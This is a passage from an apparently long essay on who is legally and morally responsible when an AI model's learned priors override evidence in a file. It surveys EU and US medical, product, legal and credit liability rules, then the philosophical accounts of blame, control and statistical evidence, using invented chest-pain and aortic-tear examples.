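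A provider could easily meet the awareness duty as written, but the experiments suggest that awareness alone achieves little. The physicians in the trial in Pakistan had 20 hours of training that covered critical evaluation of AI output, and flawed advice still lowered their scores by 14 points. Specific warnings are more promising, since the traffic light showed physicians which recommendation to doubt. For prior override, a useful statement of limitations would specify, for example, that the model gets half its cases wrong when a patient has a rare contraindication. A provider can only write this after running paired counterfactual tests.

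Article 14 leaves room for stronger measures, since it lets the provider identify steps for the deployer to carry out. These could include having the reviewer judge the case before seeing the model's answer. For one use, remote biometric identification, it already requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers might instead encourage overseers to doubt everything, and the skin cancer figures show how much correct advice physicians already reject.

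Deployers could use the trials' method to measure whether oversight works. A hospital could occasionally mix a test case with a known wrong recommendation into a reviewer's real cases and record how often the reviewer catches the error. It should also include atypical cases with correct recommendations, so that a reviewer can't pass by rejecting the recommendation in every unusual case. The wrong recommendations would have to be plausible, familiar answers, because a reviewer who catches absurd ones might still approve the head scan.

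## Who is legally liable when such an error causes harm?

When a reviewer approves a wrong recommendation, the person it harms can seek compensation from the professional, the institution that used the model, or the developer. Hardly any law addresses prior override, so these claims depend on general rules about negligence, defective products, legal practice and credit. The harmed person can usually show that the decisive fact was in the file, but most of these rules also require proof that somebody failed to meet a standard and that the failure caused the harm.

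A roughly similar claim succeeded in Canada in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A chatbot on the airline's website told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, but linked to a page on the same site that said the opposite. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer and awarded the customer about C$650, plus interest and fees. He had to prove that the airline had not taken reasonable care, that he had reasonably relied on the answer, and that he had lost money. He did not have to explain why the chatbot was wrong, and the cause may not have been a learned prior.

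### What a patient must prove

In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must prove that the doctor's work fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done, and expert witnesses usually explain it to the court. Relying on a model's advice does not lower it. A doctor who followed a recommendation that the chart contradicted is therefore in a weak position, because the patient's expert can point to the contradictory entry.

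The doctor may argue that competent colleagues miss such details too, and an expert could cite the physicians' errors on mARC as evidence that the mistake was reasonable. Courts can still find a common mistake negligent, but the doctor's defense is stronger if the detail was buried in hundreds of pages than if it was in a short summary.

Causation is often harder to prove. The useless head scan for the patient with anencephaly does little damage, so there would be little to compensate. The young smoker with a past clot could be seriously harmed if his doctor accepted a diagnosis of collapsed lung and left a new clot untreated. Suppose 70 of every 100 such patients survive with the right treatment and 40 with the wrong one. Of the 60 who die after the wrong treatment, 30 would have lived with the right one. If he died, his family could show only an even chance that the error killed him, and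 the usual rule requires more than that. Some states instead compensate for the lost chance of survival.

A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence. It may also be liable for its own negligence, for example if it bought a model without testing it on atypical patients. The patient would then have to prove that a careful hospital would have run such tests and that they would have prevented the injury. The first would be difficult to prove because few hospitals run paired counterfactual tests today.

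Insurers face similar claims under contract law. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, families allege that the insurer cut off nursing care based on a tool's prediction of how long patients would need it, regardless of what the patients' own doctors found. The company denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to continue. If the policy promises a decision based on the patient's medical need, the families have to show only that the insurer used the tool's prediction instead, not that the tool was defective.

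### Claims against US developers

State law governs most American claims against the maker of a faulty product, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death. Many states require the claimant to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. The evidence-checking agent's results on MedEinst could help show that a safer design was feasible, but not that the agent would have been right about this patient.

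Developers can also rely on their warnings. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. The judge found no negligence, citing OpenAI's warnings about errors and its efforts to reduce them. That was a defamation case about a general-purpose chatbot. A general warning would probably count for less with a product sold for diagnosis, though in medicine a US manufacturer usually has to warn the doctor but not the patient.

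The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of this software as medical devices. Congress exempted certain decision support software in 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. To qualify, the software must not analyze medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, support a health professional's decision, and let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA's current interpretation is in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued in January 2026, which replaced a 2022 version.

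A model that reads chest X-rays is therefore a device, while a model that reads charts and explains its advice may not be. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, the new guidance probably leaves software unregulated if it gives options and clear reasons, but not if it issues time-critical directives or does not show its reasoning. The FDA also relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation, and will not enforce device rules against it if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that the FDA issued the guidance without asking for public comment and that the guidance never mentions AI.

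The exemption offers little protection against a system's learned priors overriding new evidence, because every reason the doctor reviews may be correct. The new rule on single recommendations is also poorly suited to this error, because a familiar answer is the most likely to look like the only appropriate one. Software used on a scan for a suspected brain bleed might count as a device anyway because the case is urgent.

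The FDA's classification also affects lawsuits. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the manufacturer of a device that has passed the agency's full premarket approval is immune from many state-law claims. Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route that gives manufacturers much less protection. Manufacturers of exempt software get none, but a patient harmed by that software has no FDA file to use as evidence.

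Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress that would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The description seems to fit an agent that acts alone better than a system whose recommendation a doctor carries out.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people claim compensation for injuries from defective software without proving that anyone was careless. It treats software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The rules cover products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that earlier products stay under the 1985 directive,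 even if the claim is made after that date.

The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of non-professional data. Only individuals can claim. The directive does not cover a rejected loan, a lost lawsuit or a bad investment, so it matters far more for medical errors than for legal and financial ones.

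A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, its instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. A single wrong diagnosis is weak evidence of a defect, since nobody is entitled to expect a perfect diagnostic tool. A high error rate on a foreseeable group of patients, such as those with a contraindication, would be much stronger evidence. A model does not become defective just because a better one is released.

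The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. The directive lets courts presume some of this, although the defendant can always try to disprove it:

| What the court may presume | When | A case in which the model ignored the file |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The developer withholds its results on atypical cases |
| Defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The developer skipped a required check of accuracy |
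| Defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage | The model recommends a drug although the chart lists a severe allergy to it |
| Causation | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | A tool known to overlook patients' histories misses a clot in a patient who had one before |
| Either or both | Proof is excessively difficult, for example for technical reasons, and the defect or link is likely | The patient cannot find out why the model kept its first diagnosis |

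The third row will probably apply only to flagrant errors. A court might not call the diagnosis of a collapsed lung in the young smoker an obvious malfunction, because it is a defensible first guess.

A claimant who has made a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence, which could include test results and records of what the model received and answered. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany has gone further by letting courts order third parties, such as suppliers and software providers, to disclose evidence, although courts do not presume a defect if a third party refuses. A defendant there may have to compile existing information into a new document, but that is different from running a new experiment, so a developer that never tested atypical cases may have no results to disclose. The patient's expert could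 instead run a paired counterfactual test if the same version of the model were still available.

Under the directive, a third party's act or omission does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so a doctor's approval does not protect the developer. A contract cannot exclude that liability either. Approval still matters for causation. If a doctor wrote down "collapsed lung" before seeing the model's answer, the developer can argue that the patient would have received the same treatment anyway. Recording an independent judgment first, which helps against anchoring, therefore also provides evidence about who caused the harm.

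Developers also have a defense if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defense should be difficult to use for prior override, because researchers have published tests for that error since 2025. Finland's draft law omits the defense, according to the survey *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026).

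A hospital can count as a manufacturer under the directive. The term covers anyone who develops a product for their own use, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service. A hospital that retrains a purchased model on its own patients' data could fall under the second rule if the retraining created a new risk or increased an existing one.

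### Which states have adopted the directive?

Member states had to write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and many were going to be late. The table combines the August survey in Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) with later news from Germany, Ireland and Sweden. The Swedish entry comes from a parliamentary notice, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* ("Committee on Civil Affairs says yes to a new product liability act") (Sveriges riksdag, 2026).

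| State | Latest reported position |
|---|---|
| Hungary | Adopted December 16, 2025 |
| Lithuania | Adopted June 25, 2026 |
| Croatia | Adopted July 7, 2026 |
| Germany | Published October 27, 2026 |
| Sweden | Committee approval in November 2026, with a vote planned for November 25 and a proposed start on January 1, 2027 |
| Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia | Draft law in August 2026 |
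| Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Latvia, Romania | First steps but no published draft in August 2026 |
| Ireland | No published draft on December 4, 2026 |
| Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain | No known progress in August 2026 |

A patient generally can't enforce a directive against a private company before the state has adopted it into national law. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where possible, but they may not be able to read the new presumptions into an old statute. The wording of the new law may also differ between countries. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties", which would help claimants who can't explain a model's error.

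The United Kingdom is considering a similar change. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products. The Commission is consulting until January 14, 2027, and expects to publish a final report late that year.

### Careless use and the AI Act

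The Product Liability Directive does not cover a hospital, bank or law firm that uses a non-defective product carelessly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement, and it did so later that year.

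National law governs such claims, and the claimant usually has to prove both fault and causation. Some countries make this easier. In Germany, once a patient proves a gross treatment error, the court generally presumes that the error caused the injury if it could have done so. Approving a drug that the chart plainly ruled out could be such an error, while missing a subtle clue probably would not be.

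The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems but gives harmed people no right to compensation. Developers must manage risks, test for accuracy, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. High-risk systems include AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, AI that helps courts research and apply the law, and many medical devices that use AI. A law firm's own research tool is generally not considered high-risk.

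These duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them. According to the Council of the EU, they will apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also ends the rollout on August 2, 2028. The National Law Review lists credit assessment under the 2027 date and medical devices under the 2028 date.

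The delay also affects compensation. Once the duties apply, a patient who proves that a diagnostic system did not meet one of them could probably ask the court to presume a defect under the Product Liability Directive. Until August 2028, patients will have to rely on other safety rules, such as those for medical devices.

### Lawyers and courts

A lawyer who files a document in a US federal court certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a reasonable argument for changing it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm for filing decisions invented by ChatGPT and standing by those decisions after the court questioned them.

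Courts have since imposed harsher sanctions. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were fabricated, and said that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file. It also refused to award costs to the opposing lawyers, who had not noticed the fabrications.

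The statute in the Chinese guarantee dispute was genuine but the wrong one for the dates, and reading the citation wouldn't have revealed that. An American lawyer who made a comparable mistake could still breach Rule 11, since a reasonable inquiry includes checking which version of the law applies. The opponent would have to show that the argument had no reasonable basis in the governing law, which is harder than showing that a cited decision doesn't exist.

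Sanctions mostly punish the lawyer and don't compensate the client, who has to sue for malpractice. Suppose a lawyer files too late because a model gave the general time limit and missed a statute that sets a shorter one for that type of claim. The client must prove that a competent lawyer would have found the statute, which should be easy, and that the original claim would have succeeded if filed on time.

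A judge who relies on a model's mistake is generally immune from claims for damages, so the losing party's remedy is an appeal or a request for correction. On appeal, the losing party would have to show that the court applied the wrong law, but would not have to show why. In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors such as false quotations, and later explained that their staff had used AI.

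A party can also offer a model's output as evidence, such as an estimate of a company's value. A proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would apply when the party does so without an expert witness. As worded in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, the rule would hold the output to Rule 702's standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient facts and a reliable application of the method to the case. A valuation that ignored the sale of the company's best division could fail the second requirement. The party offering the output would have to show that it is reliable, so the opponent would not have to prove a defect.

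Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 has stalled. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) is the official account and covers the committee's May 7 meeting. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that a higher committee sent the rule back in June for revision and further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Until then, judges must apply the existing rules to model-generated evidence.

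### Banks and borrowers

On April 17, 2026, US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a wrong or misused model leads to losses or bad decisions. The new guidance was issued in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) and the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the FDIC, as quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), the guidance sets no enforceable standards and supervisors will not criticize banks for departing from it.

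According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, though it covers other AI models. For example, it applies to a conventional program that predicts defaults but not to a language model that reads bank statements. The excluded models are the most likely to override a loan file with what they learned from text. Neither the old guidance nor the new one gives a borrower a right to sue.

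Borrowers can rely on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation. A US lender that rejects an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, and the reasons must accurately describe the factors it considered. An applicant who sues over a false reason does not have to prove that the loan deserved approval. Suppose the bank statements show enough income, but a language model rejects the application because it resembles others that failed. A letter that gives "insufficient income" as the reason would be false if the decision did not depend on income.

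But the applicant would have to prove this, and even the lender may not know the true reason. Copying the model's own explanation into the letter would be legally risky because such explanations are unreliable. The lender could test the stated reason by raising the income in the file and running the model again. The Act also prohibits discrimination based on national origin. If a lender made extra demands of applicants only because of names in the file, as the results on *MortarBench* suggest could happen, those applicants might have a claim even if each demand was harmless on its own.

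EU data protection law gives people more insight into credit decisions. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a woman who had been refused a loan challenged the German agency that had scored her. The EU Court of Justice held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The law allows such decisions only in certain cases, and the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. A lender therefore cannot avoid these duties by having an outside company calculate the score. A wrong score does not by itself entitle the person to compensation, which requires proof of a breach of the data protection rules, actual damage and a causal link between them.

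In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court said she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the assessor had used her data to reach its result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. A rejected borrower could likewise ask how far changing the fact the lender seems to have overlooked would have changed the decision. If the answer is that it would have made no difference, the borrower has good evidence that the model ignored that fact.

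## How should responsibility be divided?

Liability law determines who must pay, but it doesn't settle who deserves blame or whether the cost falls on the right party. An invented case can test the main answers to those questions. A hospital uses a language model to read the charts of patients with chest pain. The model diagnoses a heart attack in a 48-year-old man and recommends a blood thinner. His chart also lists Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder that can weaken the aorta, the main artery from the heart, and a nurse noted much lower blood pressure in his left arm than in his right. Together these findings suggest a tear in the aorta, which a blood thinner can make fatal, so he needs a scan first. A busy clinician signs the recommendation, and the man dies.

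### Did anyone have enough control to be blamed?

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that nobody can fairly take the blame for some of the harm that learning machines do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. Nobody writes the rules that a learning machine follows, so its maker can't predict what it will do in a particular case.
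3. Often nobody can supervise the machine properly either, because it has information the operator lacks, works too fast, or would cost too much to watch.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of its mistakes, and blaming someone for them would be unjust.

Matthias's medical example is a program that finds lung cancer cells in microscope images. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias thinks it is unfair to blame the programmer for a false alarm if users knew the program's limits. Having an expert check every result would defeat the purpose, because the program is meant for places without an experienced pathologist.

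The point about supervision is weak here because the hospital in the chest pain case had an expert and the decisive findings were on the chart. The point about prediction is only partly right. Matthias is most concerned with machines that keep learning while people use them, but a hospital's model usually has fixed weights, so the developer can test the same model that the hospital will run. The developer can't foresee every answer, but it can measure how often the model overlooks a rare condition. Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against error and so doesn't settle who is responsible. That may be true of a single wrong answer, but not of the decision to sell the model. A company whose brakes fail in one car in a thousand can't predict which car will crash, but it is still responsible for selling the brakes. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for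 selling a machine without a proper warning. The remaining responsibility gap covers only harms of a kind that nobody could have foreseen.

Even then, a developer that nobody can fairly blame may still owe the family an explanation and owe later patients a correction.

### Does the clinician take too much of the blame?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite mistake, blaming the nearest human for a failure that this person had little power to prevent. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish argues that designers, managers, regulators and operators share control of a complex system, but the operator's mistake is the easiest to see after an accident, so the operator gets more blame than their share of control justifies.

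At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe that started the accident. Elish finds a similar pattern in the certification of autopilots. An autopilot counts as working if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover counts as the pilot's error. The US exemption for decision support software could have the same effect, because it relies on the professional's review, so any error that gets through looks like the professional's.

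But clinicians still have a duty to check. Patients rely on a doctor's signature because it means that a doctor has looked, and excusing every hurried signature would make it worthless. Elish's argument allows for this, since she agrees that the operators' actions made the accident at Three Mile Island worse. Her concern is how much of the blame operators deserve. A hospital could estimate a clinician's share by giving the same chart and recommendation to 20 other clinicians with the same time and display. If 15 of them approve the blood thinner, a different clinician would probably have done the same, and most of the responsibility lies with whoever designed the work. If only one does, the original clinician was probably careless.

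Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer, and the technicians could have learned of the fault only from patients who reported pain. The clinician in the chest pain case has a weaker excuse, because the chart showed the findings.

### Did anyone understand the system and answer for it?

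*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for people to remain responsible for what a machine does. It develops them for autonomous weapons, but they are meant to apply more widely. Having a person present isn't enough, because that person may only press a button when a light comes on. The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people behind it, so that its behavior would change if those changed. The second, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and to recognize that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

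The hospital's model fails the tracking condition if it would have reported a heart attack with or without Marfan syndrome on the chart. It would then have the same fault as a program that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, which told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background and so would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf. A paired counterfactual test would show whether the hospital's model has this fault.

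The tracing condition can fail even when everyone is competent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume commanders will allow for them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Similarly, the developer's engineers may know the model misses rare conditions and expect doctors to catch the errors, while the doctor who signs accepts responsibility but believes the model has used the whole chart. A hospital could address this by giving one senior doctor both the test results and the authority to withdraw the model.

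The account is less clear about whose reasons the system should track, an ambiguity Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under human control and still pursue bad goals, so a model designed only to clear the waiting room might count as being under human control. They say that whose reasons matter is a separate moral question. In medicine the answer is fairly clear, because the doctor's duty is to the patient. It is harder in lending, where the bank wants to avoid losses and the applicant wants a fair reading of the file.

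### Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply?

In his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. Because people take precautions when they would otherwise have to pay for the harm, he thought the cost should fall on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply, even if they did nothing wrong.

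Suppose 200 hospitals each use the model on 20,000 charts a year, and it causes 100 harms a year that cost $1 million each. The figures below are invented, and each row assumes that nobody else acts.

| Who acts | Precaution | Yearly cost | Harms prevented | Cost per harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Runs paired tests and corrects the failures | $2 million | 50 | $40,000 |
| Hospitals | Install software that flags findings against the recommendation | $20 million | 60 | $333,000 |
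| Clinicians | Spend five more minutes on every chart | $50 million | 30 | $1.7 million |

The developer should act first. If the software then prevents 60% of the remaining 50 harms, it costs about $667,000 per harm prevented, which is still worth paying. Spending five more minutes on every chart would cost more than the harm it prevents, but spending them only on flagged charts could be worthwhile. The patient could do almost nothing to prevent the harm. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in an encyclopedia entry on the economics of accident law, separate accidents that only one side can prevent, like this one, from those that both sides can. Leaving the cost with the patient would therefore prevent hardly any harm.

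According to a summary of *The Economics of Strict Liability*, the economist Mario Rizzo argues that courts can't reliably identify which party could have prevented a harm at lower cost, because technology keeps changing and social cost has no objective measure. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) offers a partial answer. Under the usual negligence test, named after Judge Learned Hand, a court must decide whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Under Hirschoff and Calabresi's test, the court decides only which party was in the best position to make that comparison and act on it. That decision is easy when one developer can test a model on behalf of 200 hospitals. Rizzo's objection is stronger when the developer and the hospital have each changed the system and could each have fixed it at a similar cost.

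### Changing the facts

If the developer never ran paired tests, it can't use ignorance as an excuse, because it chose not to find out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this kind of responsibility to that of a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at the time of the crash but is responsible for the earlier decision to drink. Most of the responsibility then moves to the developer, provided the tests would have included patients like this one. The hospital keeps some of it for not asking for results. A pilot should likewise check an aircraft's systems before relying on them, though pilots also have to trust engineers and inspectors.

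Now suppose the developer ran the tests and told the hospital that the model is wrong in half the cases where a rare condition rules out the usual treatment. The hospital then took a known risk and is mostly to blame, especially if it never told its clinicians. On Matthias's view, the programmer is no longer at fault once users know the limits. But the patient never agreed to the risk, and the disclosure didn't make the error more expensive to fix. If the developer could have corrected it for $2 million, the developer still pays under Calabresi's approach, even though the hospital is more to blame.

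The hospital might also have switched off the model's deferral setting. The effect depends on how certain the model was. If it gave a heart attack a probability of 55% and the cutoff was 70%, the setting would have withheld the recommendation. If it gave 97%, the setting would have made no difference, so the hospital was reckless but did not cause this death by switching it off. Elish describes a similar decision by Uber, whose self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. The local police chief nevertheless suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

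Time pressure also shifts some responsibility to the hospital. If the clinician had two minutes per chart, the hospital had forced them to either skim charts or keep other patients waiting. How much this excuses the clinician depends on where the findings were. Two minutes is enough to notice Marfan syndrome at the top of a one-page summary, but not on page 140 of the record. A clinician who falsely signs that they reviewed the whole record is also responsible for that statement. A hospital that punishes people for admitting they lacked time shares that responsibility.

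Finally, suppose the chart listed only a genetic variant that no researcher had yet linked to torn aortas. No test could have included it, and no clinician would have recognized it. This version of the case comes closest to Matthias's gap. It also isn't prior override, because the evidence did not point to a tear given what was known at the time. Nobody deserves blame for the first such death, but once someone reports the link, a developer or hospital that makes no changes is responsible for later deaths from it.

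### Should someone pay without being at fault?

The family's loss is the same whether or not anybody deserves blame. Under a fault rule, they would bear the cost of the unforeseeable death. Under strict liability, the developer or hospital pays for harm without proof of carelessness and can spread the cost over every user. In the invented example, 100 harms a year cost $25 for each of the 4 million charts. If the developer and the hospitals both take their precautions, 20 harms remain and the total falls to $10.50 a chart, with $5 for the harms and $5.50 for the precautions.

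Strict liability also affects how widely people use a risky product. Under a negligence rule, careful drivers don't pay for the accidents that still happen, so they have no financial reason to consider them when deciding how much to drive. Similarly, a developer that meets every testing standard can sell its model for use in wards where it does little good, and patients will bear the cost of its errors. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for those harms, which gives it a reason to limit such sales.

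However, making developers strictly liable while doctors remain liable only for fault could keep a useful tool out of hospitals. Suppose a model causes 100 harms a year but prevents 300 that unaided doctors would have caused. The developer pays for the 100 and gets nothing directly for the 300. It could charge hospitals more, but they will pay only to prevent harms that would have cost them money, and many wouldn't have, because patients often can't prove that a doctor was negligent. A fund that compensates patients whatever the source of the error would avoid this problem. New Zealand already compensates people for many treatment injuries without proof of fault, and the United States pays for certain vaccine injuries from a fund financed by a tax on each dose. A small charge per chart could finance a similar fund for medical errors. But insurance and shared funds weaken the incentive to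 prevent harm if everybody pays the same, so the charge should depend on how the model performs on atypical cases.

Fault rules can also discourage clinicians from overruling a model. Suppose a clinician thinks a recommendation is 60% likely to be wrong. If the hospital blames half of those who wrongly overrule the model but only a tenth of those who wrongly follow it, overruling carries a 20% risk of blame and following carries a 6% risk. A clinician who wants to avoid blame will follow advice that is probably wrong. Hospitals and courts should judge both choices by what the clinician knew and recorded at the time.

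### Does an accurate group frequency wrong the individual?

The model treated the man as a typical patient. Philosophers of law disagree about whether judging people by their group's frequencies wrongs them even when the frequencies are accurate. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines that a taxi forces Mrs. Smith off the road at night. She can't see its color, but Red Cab runs six of every ten taxis in town. A civil claim only has to be more probable than not, and there is a 60% probability that the taxi was Red Cab's, yet most people are uncomfortable with making the company pay. The discomfort remains when the probability is higher. In another of her cases, two men independently fire at a third, one with 95 pellets and the other with five, and a single pellet kills him. Convicting the first man of murder on a 95% chance that the pellet was his also seems wrong.

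Thomson suggests that such evidence lacks the right causal connection to what it is supposed to prove. If a witness reports that the taxi looked red, its being red would explain the report, but Red Cab's share of the taxis doesn't depend on which taxi caused the accident. A jury that relies on the share alone may reach the right verdict, but only by luck, and she is sympathetic to the view that this makes the verdict unjust. She doesn't claim that witnesses are more reliable than statistics, and some statistics may have the right connection. If an employer's workforce differs greatly in racial makeup from the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the difference and the employer's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

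In the chest pain case, a torn aorta would explain the lower pressure in one of the man's arms, while the frequency of heart attacks in other people has no such connection to him. But doctors need frequencies, and if his chart had shown nothing unusual, he would have had no complaint against a doctor who treated the more common disease. Thomson argues that how sure a person must be depends on how bad it would be to act on a false belief and how bad it would be to fail to act on a true one. Courts would rather acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one, but a doctor who waits for certainty may let a patient die of a heart attack. The man was wronged because the people responsible for his care relied on the general frequency although his own chart contained stronger evidence.

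Steele and Colyvan (2023), in *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, suggest a different explanation, that people doubt the statistics. Stories like the taxi case rule out such doubts, but real cases don't. In the lawsuit that inspired Thomson's story, the defendant was the only bus company officially operating on the street, but other companies' buses may have used it at certain hours. In a murder case, an expert put the chance that a random person's DNA would match at 1 in 1.1 million, which leaves out contamination and laboratory mistakes. If those produced a false match once in 1,000 cases, the likelihood ratio would be about 1,000 instead of 1.1 million.

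Colyvan had raised a related problem with Helen Regan and Scott Ferson in a 2001 paper on whether it is a crime to belong to a reference class, the group from which a statistic comes. *Are You Burdened by Your Reference Classes?* (2004) explains that their example, Charles Shonubi, had already been convicted of a drug crime when Judge Jack Weinstein proposed using statistics about other smugglers to determine his sentence. The problem is that a person belongs to many groups, and each may give a different estimate. Among 48-year-old men with chest pain, a heart attack is far more common than a torn aorta, but this isn't true of those who also have Marfan syndrome and unequal blood pressure in their arms. When an AI system lets a learned prior override new evidence, it is often, in effect, using too broad a group.

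*A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* proposes choosing the reference group with statisticians' methods for choosing between models, which generally reward accurate prediction and penalize unnecessary detail. Narrowing the group to one person doesn't work because, as *The specific evidence rule* argues, a group of one is no longer general. When a patient has a rare combination of findings, too few similar patients exist to supply a frequency, so a doctor has to reason from how diseases cause symptoms.

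Refusing to use statistics can also be unjust. Ross argues in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps* that courts should sometimes impose liability on statistical evidence alone, because otherwise people harmed by one of several companies may get nothing. California's Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). It let women who blamed their illnesses on a drug their mothers had taken claim compensation from its manufacturers in proportion to market share, even though the women couldn't identify whose pills had harmed them. Suppose the hospital sends 60% of its charts to one supplier's model and 40% to another's, and keeps no record of which model read the dead man's chart. Dividing the compensation in those proportions seems fairer than leaving his family with nothing, but a 60% share wouldn't justify blaming the first supplier for his death.

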